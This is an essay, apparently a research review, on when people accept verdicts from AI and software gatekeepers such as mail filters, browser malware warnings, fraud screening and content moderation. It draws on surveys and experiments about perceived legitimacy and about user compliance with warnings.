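# Which judgments people accept from an AI gatekeeper, and why

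## What it means to accept a gatekeeper's verdict

Software judges much of what reaches people online. Mail providers filter spam, browsers check web addresses against lists of dangerous sites, banks screen card payments for signs of fraud, and social media platforms search for posts that break their rules. AI assistants and agents, which read messages and carry out tasks for a user, now do some of this work too. Each of these systems is a gatekeeper, meaning that it judges content, a transaction or a request and acts on that judgment before or while a person encounters it. A verdict is the gatekeeper's judgment on one item, such as "malware", "fraud" or "false". The operator is the company or public body that runs the system and sets its rules.

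People put up with most of these verdicts and bitterly dispute a few. To explain the difference, we need to be precise about what the gatekeeper decided and what it would mean to accept the decision.

### One message, four questions

Suppose someone sends an email a week after an election, claiming that officials in the recipient's county threw away ballots. The sender asks for a donation to a legal fund, links to a page that installs malware, and urges recipients to confront the election staff. A mail filter may handle the email with a single action, but the email raises at least four questions.

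A security system can check whether the link is harmful by opening the page in an isolated environment and observing what it installs. Informed people broadly agree on what malware is, and hardly any reader wants it. Whether the sender is an impostor is also a factual question, although some of the evidence is outside the email, in domain registrations and in the account that collects the donations.

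The truth of the claim about the ballots is harder to settle. Officials lawfully reject some ballots, for example over a missing signature, and an angry voter might call that throwing them away. The county election office, which the email accuses, also holds the best records, so a reader who believes the email has a reason to discount the evidence against it.

The call to confront staff poses a different problem, because "confront" could mean asking questions at a public count or threatening someone in a parking lot. If the law or the operator's published rules already forbid threats, a gatekeeper's removal of one is rule enforcement, which means applying a rule that others have settled. If no settled rule gives the answer, deciding whether the call is acceptable is a moral judgment. Whether it is acceptable is also a contested question if informed people disagree about the facts, the values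 or the fair way to decide.

These answers are independent. Criminals can attach malware to a true story as easily as to a false one. A filter that blocks the email because of its link also hides an accusation against public officials. A reader who learns only that the email was blocked cannot tell which verdict led to the block.

### What a gatekeeper can do with a verdict

A verdict matters to people mainly through the action that follows it.

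| Action | Applied to the example email | What the reader can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | Shows a notice before the linked page opens | Go ahead, if the notice allows it |
| Label | Attaches a note that election officials dispute the claim | Read everything and ignore the note |
| Rank lower | Moves the email to the spam folder, or a post far down a feed | Go looking for it |
| Block | Stops the page from loading or the donation from going through | Nothing, unless the operator offers a way around |
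| Remove | Deletes the email or post | Nothing, and the reader may never know it existed |
| Refuse | An assistant declines to summarize the email or make the donation | Do the task some other way |
| Report | Sends the email to the operator, a bank or the police | Usually nothing, since the consequences fall on the sender |

Operators often combine several of these actions. *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (Martel, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) describes platforms that label, demote or remove posts after fact-checkers judge them false or misleading. The choice of action determines the damage from a false positive, which is a harmless item that the gatekeeper wrongly judged harmful. A mistaken removal does more damage than a mistaken label because the reader loses the whole message rather than a moment's attention. Two safeguards reduce the damage: an override,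 which lets the affected person go ahead despite the verdict, and an appeal, which asks someone else to review it.

It also matters who asked for the verdict. If a platform labels the ballot claim false, readers receive an imposed verdict, one they did not ask for. If a reader pastes the email into a chatbot and asks whether the claim is true, the answer is a requested verdict, which the reader is free to ignore. The same verdict can be requested by one person and imposed on another. A user who tells an AI agent to clear out dubious mail has requested its judgments, but the senders have not.

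### Five meanings of acceptance

A finding that people "accept" a filter could mean several different things. In the weakest sense, they accept it because they haven't noticed it. If a mail provider deletes an email before the recipient sees it, the recipient won't object, but we can't tell from this what they would think of the deletion if they knew about it.

Complying is a matter of behavior. A reader may turn back from the malicious page only because the browser at work doesn't let them continue, and then open the link on a phone at home. The psychologist Tom Tyler and his co-author Mentovich give a parallel from traffic law in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect* (2023). They point to drivers who stop talking on a cell phone when a patrol car comes into view, and note that people often return to their old behavior once the authority has left.

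Relying on a verdict means treating it as a reason to believe or do something. The reader who asks a chatbot about the ballots and then forwards its answer to a relative is relying on that answer, and a patient who follows a doctor's advice is relying on the advice. Relying on a verdict does not give authority to whoever issued it, since the patient may still deny that the doctor has any right to impose the treatment.

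People can also be satisfied with a result without accepting the gatekeeper's right to decide. Someone who detests the party behind the email may be delighted that a platform removed it and still think that platforms have no business removing political claims. A person can also accept the gatekeeper's right to decide but reject its decision. A reader who believes the ballot claim may consider the "false" label a mistake but still hold that somebody has to check such posts and that this operator's process is an appropriate way to do it.

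Research on courts shows that these attitudes can diverge widely within one population. For *Losing, but Accepting*, Gibson, Lodge and Woodson (2014) asked more than a thousand Americans to choose the most important of three legal issues, then told all of them that the Supreme Court had ruled against their view. About 69 percent wanted an effort to challenge the ruling, and about 75 percent would have backed a constitutional amendment to overturn it. But 57 percent opposed removing the justices who had voted against their view, so at least a quarter of the respondents wanted both to fight the ruling and to keep the justices who made it.

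### Perceived and normative legitimacy

Granting a gatekeeper the right to decide is close to what social scientists call perceived legitimacy, which is people's belief that a decision-maker has that right even when they dislike the decision. A decision-maker has normative legitimacy if it actually has the right, whatever people believe. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) draw the same distinction in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, treating normative legitimacy as a standard of justification and perceived legitimacy as an attitude that can be measured. Philosophers disagree about what would give a decision-maker the right to decide, and surveys alone cannot settle that question.

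*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) divides the normative question into the legitimacy of an outcome, of a procedure and of a structure. For the example email, the outcome question is whether mistaken blocks fall mostly on one party's supporters. The procedural question is whether the sender can learn the reason and object. The structural question is who wrote the rule on election claims and who had a say in it. A filter could do well on one of these and badly on the others.

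Perceived legitimacy can therefore be undeserved. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) quotes Robert MacCoun's warning that people's liking for fair procedures leaves them "susceptible to manipulation and exploitation". An operator could build a courteous appeals page but almost never reverse a decision, and users might still think better of the operator for providing the page.

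### Tyler on fair procedure

Tyler argues that people defer to authorities mainly because of how the authorities treat them. Tyler and Mentovich name four elements of fair treatment. Voice is the chance to give one's side before the decision. Neutrality means deciding on relevant information and applying rules consistently. Respect means courtesy and regard for people's rights, and trust is the belief that the decision-maker means well. According to this account, fair treatment signals to people that they are full members of the group the authority represents, so they feel obliged to defer even when they lose.

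Meares and Tyler (2014) argue in *Justice Sotomayor and the Jurisprudence of Procedural Justice* that procedural justice matters more than whether people agree with a decision. Their evidence includes an interview study about Supreme Court rulings on abortion. People who thought the Court decided fairly felt obliged to defer to it and did not support stripping it of authority over the issue.

Esaiasson and colleagues dispute how much an authority can increase acceptance through fair procedures. They object that much of the supporting research measures how fair people felt a procedure was, and people who get what they want tend to judge the procedure more kindly. For a change in procedure to raise acceptance, it must first change perceived fairness, which must then change acceptance. The total effect is the product of these two links. If each had a strength of 0.3 on a common scale, to take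 an invented figure, the total effect would be only 0.09. Across 28 experiments, they found that getting the preferred outcome was by far the strongest influence on acceptance.

Their experiments concerned public policies, such as a ban on religious symbols in schools, whereas most research in Tyler's tradition concerns decisions about individuals. Verdicts on a single email or payment look more like decisions about individuals, so there is some reason to think Tyler's account applies to them. But the account relies on a sense of shared group membership, and it is far from obvious what group a spam filter could represent. Tyler and Mentovich describe an experiment in which disrespect from an experimenter lowered Berkeley students' self-esteem when the experimenter wore a Berkeley sweater, but not a Stanford one.

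A recent experiment on AI hiring suggests that people want a procedure to do more than correct mistakes. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between pairs of hypothetical screening systems. Offering human review after a rejection raised the chance that a respondent chose a system by about 16 percentage points. If applicants valued review only as a way to fix errors, it should have had a larger effect when the system wrongly rejected 30 percent of qualified applicants than when it rejected 10 percent, but the effect was about the same. Accuracy also mattered a great deal. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 percent raised the chance of choosing a system by about 28 points. The experiment did not include an error-free system, and respondents did not learn how well the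 human review worked.

### Gibson on institutional support

The political scientist James Gibson focuses on an institution's standing over time. He distinguishes specific support, which is approval of an institution's recent decisions, from diffuse support, which is goodwill that leads people to tolerate decisions they oppose. In an interview for a University of Virginia School of Law podcast, he compared diffuse support to loyalty between friends, which usually survives a single transgression but may not survive repeated ones.

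Gibson's survey questions follow from this idea. In *Do the Effects of Unpopular Supreme Court Rulings Linger?*, he asked Americans in 2023 whether they agreed that it might be better to do away with the Supreme Court if it began making many decisions that most people disagreed with, that justices who consistently make unpopular decisions should lose their posts, and that the Court should be less independent. People who disagree with all three show high diffuse support. In the earlier experiment with three legal issues, support for the Court as an institution had a correlation of 0.42 with willingness to accept the unwelcome ruling.

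The goodwill has limits. The 2022 Dobbs ruling, which ended the constitutional right to abortion in the United States, substantially damaged the Court's legitimacy. Gibson found that the loss persisted into 2023, though support might be recovering. If a long-established court can lose legitimacy through one ruling on a moral issue, operators with a much shorter history probably have less goodwill to draw on.

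### Five survey items and the test of disagreement

Pan and colleagues adapted this tradition to content moderation, in which platforms decide which posts stay up. After each decision, participants rated five statements on a five-point scale. In the table, "the process" stands for the decision-maker the participant had read about.

| Item | Statement | Closest meaning of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
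| Satisfaction | I am satisfied with the way the process handled this decision | Being satisfied |
| Trust | The process can be trusted | Relying |
| Impartiality | The process can be fair and impartial | A possible reason for granting the right |
| Continued use | Facebook should keep using the process for these decisions | Granting the right |
| Right to decide | The process should be the authority making these decisions | Granting the right |

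The items on trust, continued use and the right to decide come from Gibson's work on national high courts, and the one on impartiality comes from a study of state supreme courts. Pan and colleagues added the answers into one score. The answers were closely related (internal consistency was 0.92 out of a maximum of 1). But because the score combines questions about satisfaction and authority, a high score could partly reflect pleasure at the outcome. Answers can also differ between items. When asked to compare decision-makers directly, participants most often named algorithms as the most impartial, but not as the most trusted.

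A subtler change from Gibson's approach is that the adapted statements leave out the unpopular or disagreeable decisions that two of his three questions about the Court mention. Someone who agrees with a verdict can therefore endorse all five statements without considering who should have the right to decide. This is the problem of outcome agreement, the match between a verdict and what the person would have decided anyway. Gibson and his co-authors write that "Legitimacy is for losers", meaning that it matters when people disagree with a decision.

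Martel and colleagues asked 3,000 Americans a version of the same five items about various panels and other decision-makers, but restored the missing condition by telling them to imagine that each had made a decision they disagreed with. This isolates the right to decide more cleanly, although imagining a disagreement about an unspecified post is surely milder than seeing one's own post disappear.

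Support among people who lose can also change. In an experiment reported in *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), all 181 participants saw policy decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who explored a display of other participants' views and recorded experiences rated the decisions as more legitimate. AI conducted the interviews and helped build the display, but the decisions were presented as majority votes, so the result is more about the setting of a decision than the authority of a machine.

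The most informative person to ask about the example email's "false" label is therefore a reader who believes the ballots went missing. It is hard to find a comparable person for the malware verdict, because almost nobody wants malware. High approval of malware blocking is therefore weak evidence that people grant browsers a right to decide. The owner of a harmless website that the browser blocked by mistake, or a reader who needed to open that site, would provide better evidence.

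## Surveys and experiments on which tasks people would give to AI

Most research on attitudes to AI questions the general public, although the people a gatekeeper rules against show most clearly whether its right to decide is accepted. Pollsters ask whether AI should have a part in a particular task. Psychologists describe the same decision to different groups and change only whether a person or a machine makes it. Because the respondents are not subject to these decisions, their answers show which tasks they consider suitable for AI in advance, not how people react when AI rules against them.

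### Polls about roles for AI

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organization, asked 5,023 US adults in June 2025 what role AI should play in ten areas (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*). The table gives the percentages for eight of the areas and leaves out people who were unsure or did not answer.

| Area | Big role | Small role | No role |
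|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for financial crimes | 35 | 35 | 13 |
| Searching for fraud in government benefits claims | 32 | 38 | 15 |
| Identifying suspects in a crime | 23 | 38 | 22 |
| Providing mental health support | 11 | 34 | 36 |
| Selecting who should serve on a jury | 5 | 28 | 47 |
| Making decisions about how to govern the country | 4 | 23 | 60 |
| Judging whether two people could fall in love | 3 | 16 | 66 |
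| Advising people about their faith in God | 3 | 8 | 73 |

Seventy percent of respondents see at least a small role for AI in finding financial crime, and the same share see one in finding benefit fraud. The figure is 61 percent for identifying suspects, 27 percent for governing the country and about 11 percent for religious advice. Support for using AI to catch fraud is weaker than the 70 percent suggests, because at most half of those people want it to play a big role. The share wanting a big role for AI was highest for weather forecasting, at 35 percent.

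Many Americans seem to want both AI's help and control over how it is used. In the same survey, 73 percent were willing to let AI assist them at least a little with daily activities, but only 13 percent would let it assist them a lot. Sixty-one percent wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives.

Pew did not ask about checking political claims. The nearest recent evidence concerns people's confidence in their own judgment. In the summer of 2026, AP-NORC (2026), a polling center run by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, surveyed 1,036 US adults. Sixty-two percent said it was easy to tell fact from opinion, but only 37 percent said it was easy to know whether information is true. People may therefore want more help with checking facts than with recognizing opinions. However, AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) reports that only 9 percent were extremely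 or very confident that information from AI is reliable, and only 20 percent found such information easy to verify.

Surveys outside the United States often ask about AI in general. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analyzed provisional World Values Survey answers from 40,960 people in 24 country samples on whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Optimism about science and technology was the strongest predictor of a favorable answer, and was among the leading predictors in every sample. When the researchers sorted respondents into eleven groups by their values, the favorable share ranged from 49 to 62 percent. They caution that thinking AI is good for society, being willing to use it, and being willing to hand decisions to it are three different things.

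Even a poll about specific tasks leaves out much of what could make a verdict acceptable. A "role" for AI in searching for financial crime, for example, could mean adding a case to an analyst's list or freezing a customer's account. Pew did not tell respondents who would run the system, how often it would accuse innocent people, or who would do the work otherwise. The hiring experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that errors alone could change many answers.

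Stated opinions also don't reliably predict behavior. Half of AP-NORC's respondents had little or no confidence in information from AI, yet the share using chatbots every day had risen from 6 to 11 percent in two years.

### One hundred uses of AI

With a longer list of tasks, researchers can look for what the acceptable ones have in common. In Germany, Brauner and colleagues had found that perceived risks and benefits explained most of the differences in how people valued 71 AI scenarios. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, suspected that other concerns matter when people judge what someone does with AI. They wrote 100 short descriptions, 80 about using AI and 20 about treating it well or badly, for example by thanking an assistant.

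The 589 American participants resembled the US population in sex, age and political affiliation. Each read 12 of the descriptions and ticked whichever of five qualities applied: the use is risky, benefits someone, is dishonest, is unnatural, or reduces accountability. They then rated how acceptable each use was, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Each use received about 70 ratings.

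To predict a use's average rating, the researchers took the share of people who ticked each quality and multiplied it by a weight. For uses by organizations, their estimates give this formula:

acceptability = 5.92 − 1.64 × risk + 1.05 × benefit − 2.27 × dishonesty − 2.62 × unnaturalness − 0.99 × reduced accountability

Of the participants asked about AI that determines criminal sentences without human review, 91 percent called it risky, 20 percent saw a benefit, 39 percent called it dishonest, 50 percent called it unnatural, and 62 percent thought it reduced accountability. The formula gives 1.83, and the actual average was 1.85. For AI that detects fraud in financial transactions, 33 percent called it risky, 67 percent saw a benefit, 3 percent called it dishonest, 17 percent called it unnatural, and 21 percent thought it reduced accountability. The formula gives 5.36, and the actual average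 was 5.60.

Eriksson and colleagues used the five qualities to predict how acceptable people would find each use, with a model fitted to the other 99. The predictions explained 91.4 percent of the variance in average ratings. Risk and benefit alone explained 69.6 percent, so the other three qualities add information that those two don't provide.

The 91.4 percent applies to averages, however. Individuals disagreed a great deal, and differences between uses accounted for only 36.7 percent of the variance in single ratings. The result may also be circular, because people who dislike a use for some other reason may tick "risky" and "dishonest" to match their verdict. To guard against this, the researchers separated participants who found a use acceptable from those who found it unacceptable, and gave the perceptions of both groups equal weight. The qualities still explained 46.6 percent of the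 variance on this strict test. The true share is probably between 46.6 and 91.4 percent.

Many of the 100 uses involve judging people or watching their conduct. On the seven-point scale, 4 is neutral.

| Use of AI | Average acceptability |
|---|---|
| Detecting fraud in financial transactions | 5.60 |
| Monitoring employees' productivity | 4.56 |
| Monitoring public spaces for potential crime | 4.35 |
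| Predicting and preventing crimes | 4.00 |
| Automatically issuing traffic tickets and minor penalties | 3.70 |
| Evaluating employees and deciding on promotions | 3.64 |
| Determining eligibility for government benefits | 3.59 |
| Monitoring violations of social norms in public | 3.42 |
| Grading students without human review | 3.23 |
| Deciding university admissions | 2.90 |
| Hiring without human review | 2.73 |
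| Judging small claims and civil disputes | 2.64 |
| Deciding asylum and immigration cases | 2.42 |
| Determining criminal sentences without human review | 1.85 |

Fraud detection was the seventh most acceptable of all 100 uses, and criminal sentencing was the seventh least acceptable. The uses in the middle of the table don't divide neatly into applying rules, which people accept, and moral judgment, which they reject. Uses involving speeding and benefits eligibility both scored below neutral, even though speeding is against a settled rule and eligibility usually depends on written criteria. Watching public spaces for crime takes more interpretation, yet it scored above neutral.

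Most of the uses rated neutral or higher have AI detect something, while most of those rated below neutral have it decide what happens to someone. This distinction fits the ratings better. The exception is monitoring social norms, where AI only watches but the standard is vague. Differences in wording make the uses harder to compare, since the items on hiring, grading and sentencing rule out human review and the fraud item doesn't mention it. Participants might have rated fraud detection lower if its description had ended with an account being frozen.

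### Objective tasks and moral decisions

The idea that people are more willing to rely on machines for some tasks than for others owes much to two sets of experiments from the late 2010s. *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) describes six experiments with more than 56,000 participants. Castelo and colleagues argue that people see machines as logical but lacking intuition and emotion. This would lead people to trust algorithms with tasks that seem objective, or based on measurable facts, and distrust them with tasks that seem to depend on opinion or feeling.

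One experiment compared how often people clicked on advertisements for advice from a human or from an algorithm. For financial advice, 1.8 percent of viewers clicked on the human's advertisement and 1.6 percent on the algorithm's, no real difference. For dating advice, the rates were 2.1 and 0.5 percent. Unlike a poll, the experiment measured behavior, although clicking takes almost no effort.

The same task can seem more or less objective depending on how it is described. In another experiment, the researchers asked participants to rely on an algorithm's forecast of a stock index. Participants relied on it about half as much when share prices were described as driven by feelings and intuition as when they were described as driven by numerical indicators. The difference largely disappeared when participants had first read that algorithms can compose music and recognize emotions. Boston University's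 *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* reports a related test of two advertisements for algorithmic dating advice. More people clicked on the one that called objective, quantifiable data the best way to choose a partner.

This matters for gatekeepers because some of their tasks could be presented as either measurement or judgment. Suppose a platform tells a user that a post "scored 87 out of 100 for hostility". The number makes the verdict look like a measurement, but someone still had to decide what counts as hostile and where to set the limit. If the experimental findings also apply to gatekeepers, presenting a verdict as a score could lead people to trust a judgment that is still contested.

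*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, a 2018 paper by the psychologists Bigman and Gray, reported nine studies of moral decisions that put lives or liberty at stake. Participants read that either a human or a machine would make the decision, then rated how appropriate that was on a five-point scale.

| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
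| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| A risky operation on a child, who then dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| A drone strike that kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

In the last two scenarios, the human and the machine made the same choice with the same result, so the gap cannot be explained by people expecting machines to choose worse. Participants were averse to the machine deciding even when the decision turned out well. Bigman and Gray attribute this aversion to the belief that machines lack a full mind. In the parole study, participants thought the computer had some ability to think and plan (2.7 out of 5) but almost no capacity to feel (1.2). Both perceptions statistically accounted for part of the gap.

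These are extreme cases. Few people would think a spam filter, for example, needs to understand emotions such as remorse. The descriptions may also have widened the gap. In the surgery and drone scenarios, participants read that the computer had no emotional compassion. The parole scenario did not include this statement, but it described the prisoner's remorse and the victims' emotional testimony as important to the decision.

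Bigman and Gray also found that the aversion shrank when the machine only advised a human who made the final decision, and when they made the machine's superior expertise especially obvious. Describing the machine as more capable of feeling did not reduce it. But in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett found across four studies with 2,604 participants that people expected AI advisers to favor the greatest total benefit over other moral considerations, and distrusted advisers who reason this way.

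### AI as an enforcer of other people's rules

The dilemmas in these studies had no agreed answer. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) studied how people react when someone else has already settled the moral question and AI only has to uphold the answer. They call this form of rule enforcement moral compliance and contrast it with moral decision-making.

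Nyilasy and colleagues give forced labor as an example. A clothing company that has committed to international labor standards has already decided that forced labor is wrong. It still needs someone or something to check suppliers against those standards, even when dropping a supplier would be expensive. A manager whose bonus depends on profit has a reason to ignore violations. The researchers predicted that people would see less of this self-interest in a machine, and would think better of a company that used one.

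In the first four studies, participants read about a company that had put either an AI system called Evalu8 or a human in charge of enforcing its ethical rules. The AI and the human had the same training and did the same work, and both descriptions mentioned the financial temptation to be lax. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how willing they were to buy from the company. The score in the banking study also included how appropriate they found the enforcer's actions.

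| Study | Participants | Setting | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 259 adults | Athletic shoes | 4.88 | 4.53 |
| 2 | 396 Australian students | Milk | 5.14 | 4.64 |
| 2 | Same students | T-shirts | 4.86 | 4.48 |
| 3 | 299 adults | Banking | 5.24 | 4.21 |
| 4 | 601 adults | Shoes, nothing said about the enforcer's past | 4.85 | 4.53 |
| 4 | Same adults | Shoes, enforcer had put profit before ethics | 3.49 | 3.19 |

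Participants favored the company with the AI in every comparison, usually by a third to half a point. Each person in the second and fourth studies saw only one version of the scenario. The second study used milk as well as T-shirts to check that the effect did not depend on products people already associate with abuses. It also changed the motive in the scenario from increasing profits to avoiding interruptions to production.

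The banking study tested the explanation. Participants rated the AI 3.02 out of 7 on average for ulterior motives, compared with 4.36 for the human, and this difference statistically accounted for part of the AI's advantage. But they rated motives after evaluating the bank, so someone who already liked the arrangement might have attributed better motives to the AI for that reason.

In their fifth study, Nyilasy and colleagues compared rule enforcement with moral judgment. They told 302 Americans about a clothing company that wanted to treat workers fairly but could make more money by relaxing its standards. Half read that the company had adopted external rules and needed someone to apply them consistently. The other half read that it had no such rules and needed someone to define acceptable practice. Participants then used a slider to show whether they thought the AI Evalu8 or a human named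 Everett would produce more ethical outcomes, from 0 (fully favoring the human) to 100 (fully favoring the AI).

The average was 46.9 for applying the rules and 34.5 for defining them. People's explanations followed the same pattern. When rules already existed, 35 percent mentioned AI's lack of ulterior motives, compared with 18 percent when no rules existed. The share who said moral situations need a human was 33 percent when rules existed and 52 percent when the task was to define them.

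The fifth study therefore supports the contrast between the two tasks, but it does not show that people prefer AI as an enforcer. The average of 46.9 is slightly on the human's side of the midpoint, but the answers varied too widely to distinguish it from an even split. One possible reason for the difference from the earlier studies is that their participants never compared the AI and the human side by side. Another is that the earlier scenarios ended by mentioning executives, a word the researchers dropped from the fifth study in case it had skewed the results. People may prefer AI to an executive with a bonus at stake, but not to humans in general.

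All the participants also judged as customers or observers, so none had to imagine being a supplier that lost its contract because Evalu8 misread an audit report. People could be especially unforgiving of a machine that makes such a mistake. *How Humans Judge Machines*, a book based on dozens of experiments with Americans, concludes that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. If so, even people who see no bad motive behind a machine's harmful verdict may not excuse it as well meant.

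### Suspicion of the operator

A machine with no desires can still carry out the wishes of an operator who stands to gain. An important question for AI gatekeepers is whether AI keeps its advantage when people suspect this.

In the fourth study, Nyilasy and colleagues told some participants that the enforcer, AI or human, had previously put financial gain ahead of ethical guidelines. They expected this to erase the AI's advantage because both enforcers would seem self-interested. But willingness to buy fell by more than 1.3 points for both, and the AI kept its lead of about 0.3 points. The researchers suggest the lead persisted because people deeply believe that humans are selfish. Participants still saw more ulterior motives in the human, so the study did not test what happens when the two seem equally selfish.

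For an operator, the drop in the AI's score matters more than its remaining lead over humans. The bad record lowered the score about four times as much as not being human raised it. An AI known to put profit first also scored much lower than a human about whom participants had heard nothing bad (3.49 versus 4.53). The presumption that AI has no ulterior motives seems to help it only until people learn otherwise.

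Even this result concerns the AI's record, not the motives of whoever runs it. Participants knew that the company paid its executives according to its financial performance, and the AI still kept its lead. But nobody told them that those executives had chosen Evalu8's thresholds or could overrule its findings. Nyilasy and colleagues leave the effect of such motives to future research, noting that people might believe that employees can pass their motives on to an AI, or that the AI will keep such employees in check.

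Flanders and Nungsari describe two reasons people may view AI favorably. Some people trust institutions to govern it responsibly, while others welcome it as a replacement for people they distrust. The second reason applies only if the AI seems independent of the distrusted people. Software that processes permits may reassure citizens who suspect the clerk at the counter of taking bribes, but it should do little to reassure those who suspect the ministry that commissioned it.

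Trust in an operator can also change quickly when its leadership does. AP-NORC found that the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26 percent in 2024 to 49 percent in 2026, after their party won the presidency. Among Democrats, it fell from 72 to 41 percent. Trust in a federal agency's AI gatekeeper might well swing in the same way, even if nobody changed its code.

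Publishing the rules might limit suspicion, and some evidence suggests that clarity affects how people behave under machine enforcement. In a German laboratory experiment reported in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025), participants privately saw a randomly drawn number and were paid according to the number they reported. Reporting a higher number than the one drawn earned more money but risked detection and a fine. When the checking process was transparent, people cheated to a similar extent whether a human or a machine checked them. When it was unclear, they cheated more under the machine, and their reports tended toward either complete honesty or the largest possible lie. The experiment measured cheating, not whether people accepted the enforcer's authority, but it gives operators a practical reason to explain how their systems check people.

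No experiment described here varied only who operated the AI. In a direct test, researchers would tell different groups that different organizations ran the same software, with the same rules and error rate, and then ask people whose own requests it had refused whether they accepted the decision.

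## Malware warnings and blocked payments

Fraud detection ranked near the top of the hundred uses of AI that Eriksson and colleagues tested, but the people who rated it had no payment of their own at stake. Browser warnings are a harder test because they interrupt someone who wants to open a particular page. Users can override most of these warnings, so browser makers can count how often people obey them.

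### How a browser decides that a site is dangerous

Most of the judging happens before anyone visits the site. Google's Safe Browsing service scans the web for pages that spread malware or that phish, meaning that they trick visitors into giving away passwords and other secrets. It puts the pages it finds on a list, which both Chrome and Firefox have used. Google's *Real-time, privacy-preserving URL protection* (2024) explains how Chrome consults the list without telling Google which pages a person opens:

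1. Chrome looks for the address in a stored set of addresses known to be safe. If it finds the address there, a quicker check on the device is enough.
2. Otherwise, Chrome converts the address into a hash, a 32-byte string that works like a fingerprint, and keeps only the first 4 bytes.
3. It encrypts this fragment and sends it to a server run by another company, Fastly, which strips out details that could identify the user and passes the fragment on.
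4. Safe Browsing returns the full hash of every listed address that begins with the same 4 bytes.
5. Chrome compares these with the full hash of the page. If one matches, Chrome shows a warning.

A four-byte fragment has about 4.3 billion possible values, far fewer than the number of possible web addresses, so the fragment alone does not reveal the page. Chrome used to check a list stored on the device, which it refreshed every 30 to 60 minutes. That was too slow, because most dangerous sites exist for less than 10 minutes.

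Even an up-to-date list contains only sites that Safe Browsing has already confirmed as unsafe. For users who opt in to Enhanced Protection, Chrome also uses machine-learning classifiers, which estimate from a page's features whether it is dangerous. *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* (Bawa, Lim and Lu, 2025) describes one for pages that falsely tell visitors their computer is infected and sell them a repair. When a page uses certain tricks, such as taking control of the keyboard, Chrome runs a small language model on the device. The model extracts signals from the page, such as its apparent purpose. Safe Browsing combines these with other information about the site and makes the final decision.

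In all these cases the user sees a full-page warning in place of the site. Chrome shows milder warnings when the threat is less certain. *"Lookalike" Warnings in Google Chrome*, a page from Chromium, the open-source project behind the browser, covers addresses that resemble well-known ones, such as "goog0le.com". Chrome shows a full-page warning if the resemblance is strong and a small bubble if it is weaker. Either warning means that the user should check that the site is the intended one, not that the site is malicious.

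Whether a warning comes from a list or a classifier matters for its legitimacy. A listed site has already been found dangerous, whereas a classifier may be estimating the danger of a page that nobody has examined. A visitor who sees the same full-page warning in both cases can't tell how certain the judgment is. Google (2024) partly addressed this for downloads by separating warnings about "suspicious" files from those about "dangerous" ones, with different icons, colors and wording. It reported that people bypassed fewer warnings and heeded them faster, but gave no figures.

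### What people do when they see the warning

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) provided the first large-scale evidence of how people respond to browser warnings in everyday use. It covered more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox, mostly from May and June 2013. Many participants in earlier laboratory studies had ignored warnings, but some later said they did so because they felt safe in a laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

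The table shows the percentage of warnings that people clicked through to reach the site.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2 | 23.2 |
| Phishing | 9.1 | 18.0 |
| Certificate problem | 33.0 | 70.2 |

In Akhawe and Felt's study of browser warnings, people obeyed at least three-quarters of the malware and phishing warnings, even though they could have overridden every one. The data came only from users who had agreed to share statistics with the browser makers. Akhawe and Felt suspected that these users override warnings more readily than others do, so users as a whole may have overridden even fewer.

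Technically skilled people sometimes ignore warnings too. Firefox users on Linux, an operating system popular with this group, clicked through 34.8 percent of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9 percent for Windows users. Linux offers no special protection against phishing, so some Linux users may have been too confident in their own judgment.

Trust in the blocked site also affects whether people heed a warning. *Your Reputation Precedes You* (Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues, 2014) analyzed nearly 3.9 million Chrome malware warnings. People ignored 13.1 percent of warnings about sites that were new to them, but 25.4 percent of warnings about sites they had visited before. In an accompanying survey, participants said that a well-known site was unlikely to contain malware, so the warning was probably a mistake. They didn't seem to realize that attackers can break into a reputable site and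 temporarily use it to spread malware.

One of the few times people disagree with a malware warning is when they know the site and doubt that it has any malware. They are about twice as likely to override the warning in that case, but they still obey it about three times out of four. Their obedience despite this doubt is better evidence of deference than any opinion poll about malware.

How often people ignore malware warnings varies a great deal from day to day. Over four weeks, the share of ignored warnings ranged from 15.6 to 54.3 percent for familiar sites and from 9.3 to 17.2 percent for new ones. Almuhimedi and colleagues could not fully explain the swings, but an incident from February 2013 suggests that other people's advice matters. A compromised advertising network triggered warnings on popular sites, including YouTube and ABC News. A few news outlets recommended heeding the warnings,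 and the share of malware warnings people ignored fell from 15 to 8 percent.

Warnings also reduce clicks on phishing emails. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) describes a large, long-running study in which an organization's staff received simulated phishing messages. Staff who saw no warnings clicked on 3,964 links, compared with 1,427 for those who saw short warnings and 1,289 for those who saw detailed ones. Detailed warnings did only slightly better than short ones, so most of the benefit seems to come from having a warning at all.

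### Certificate warnings and the cost of false alarms

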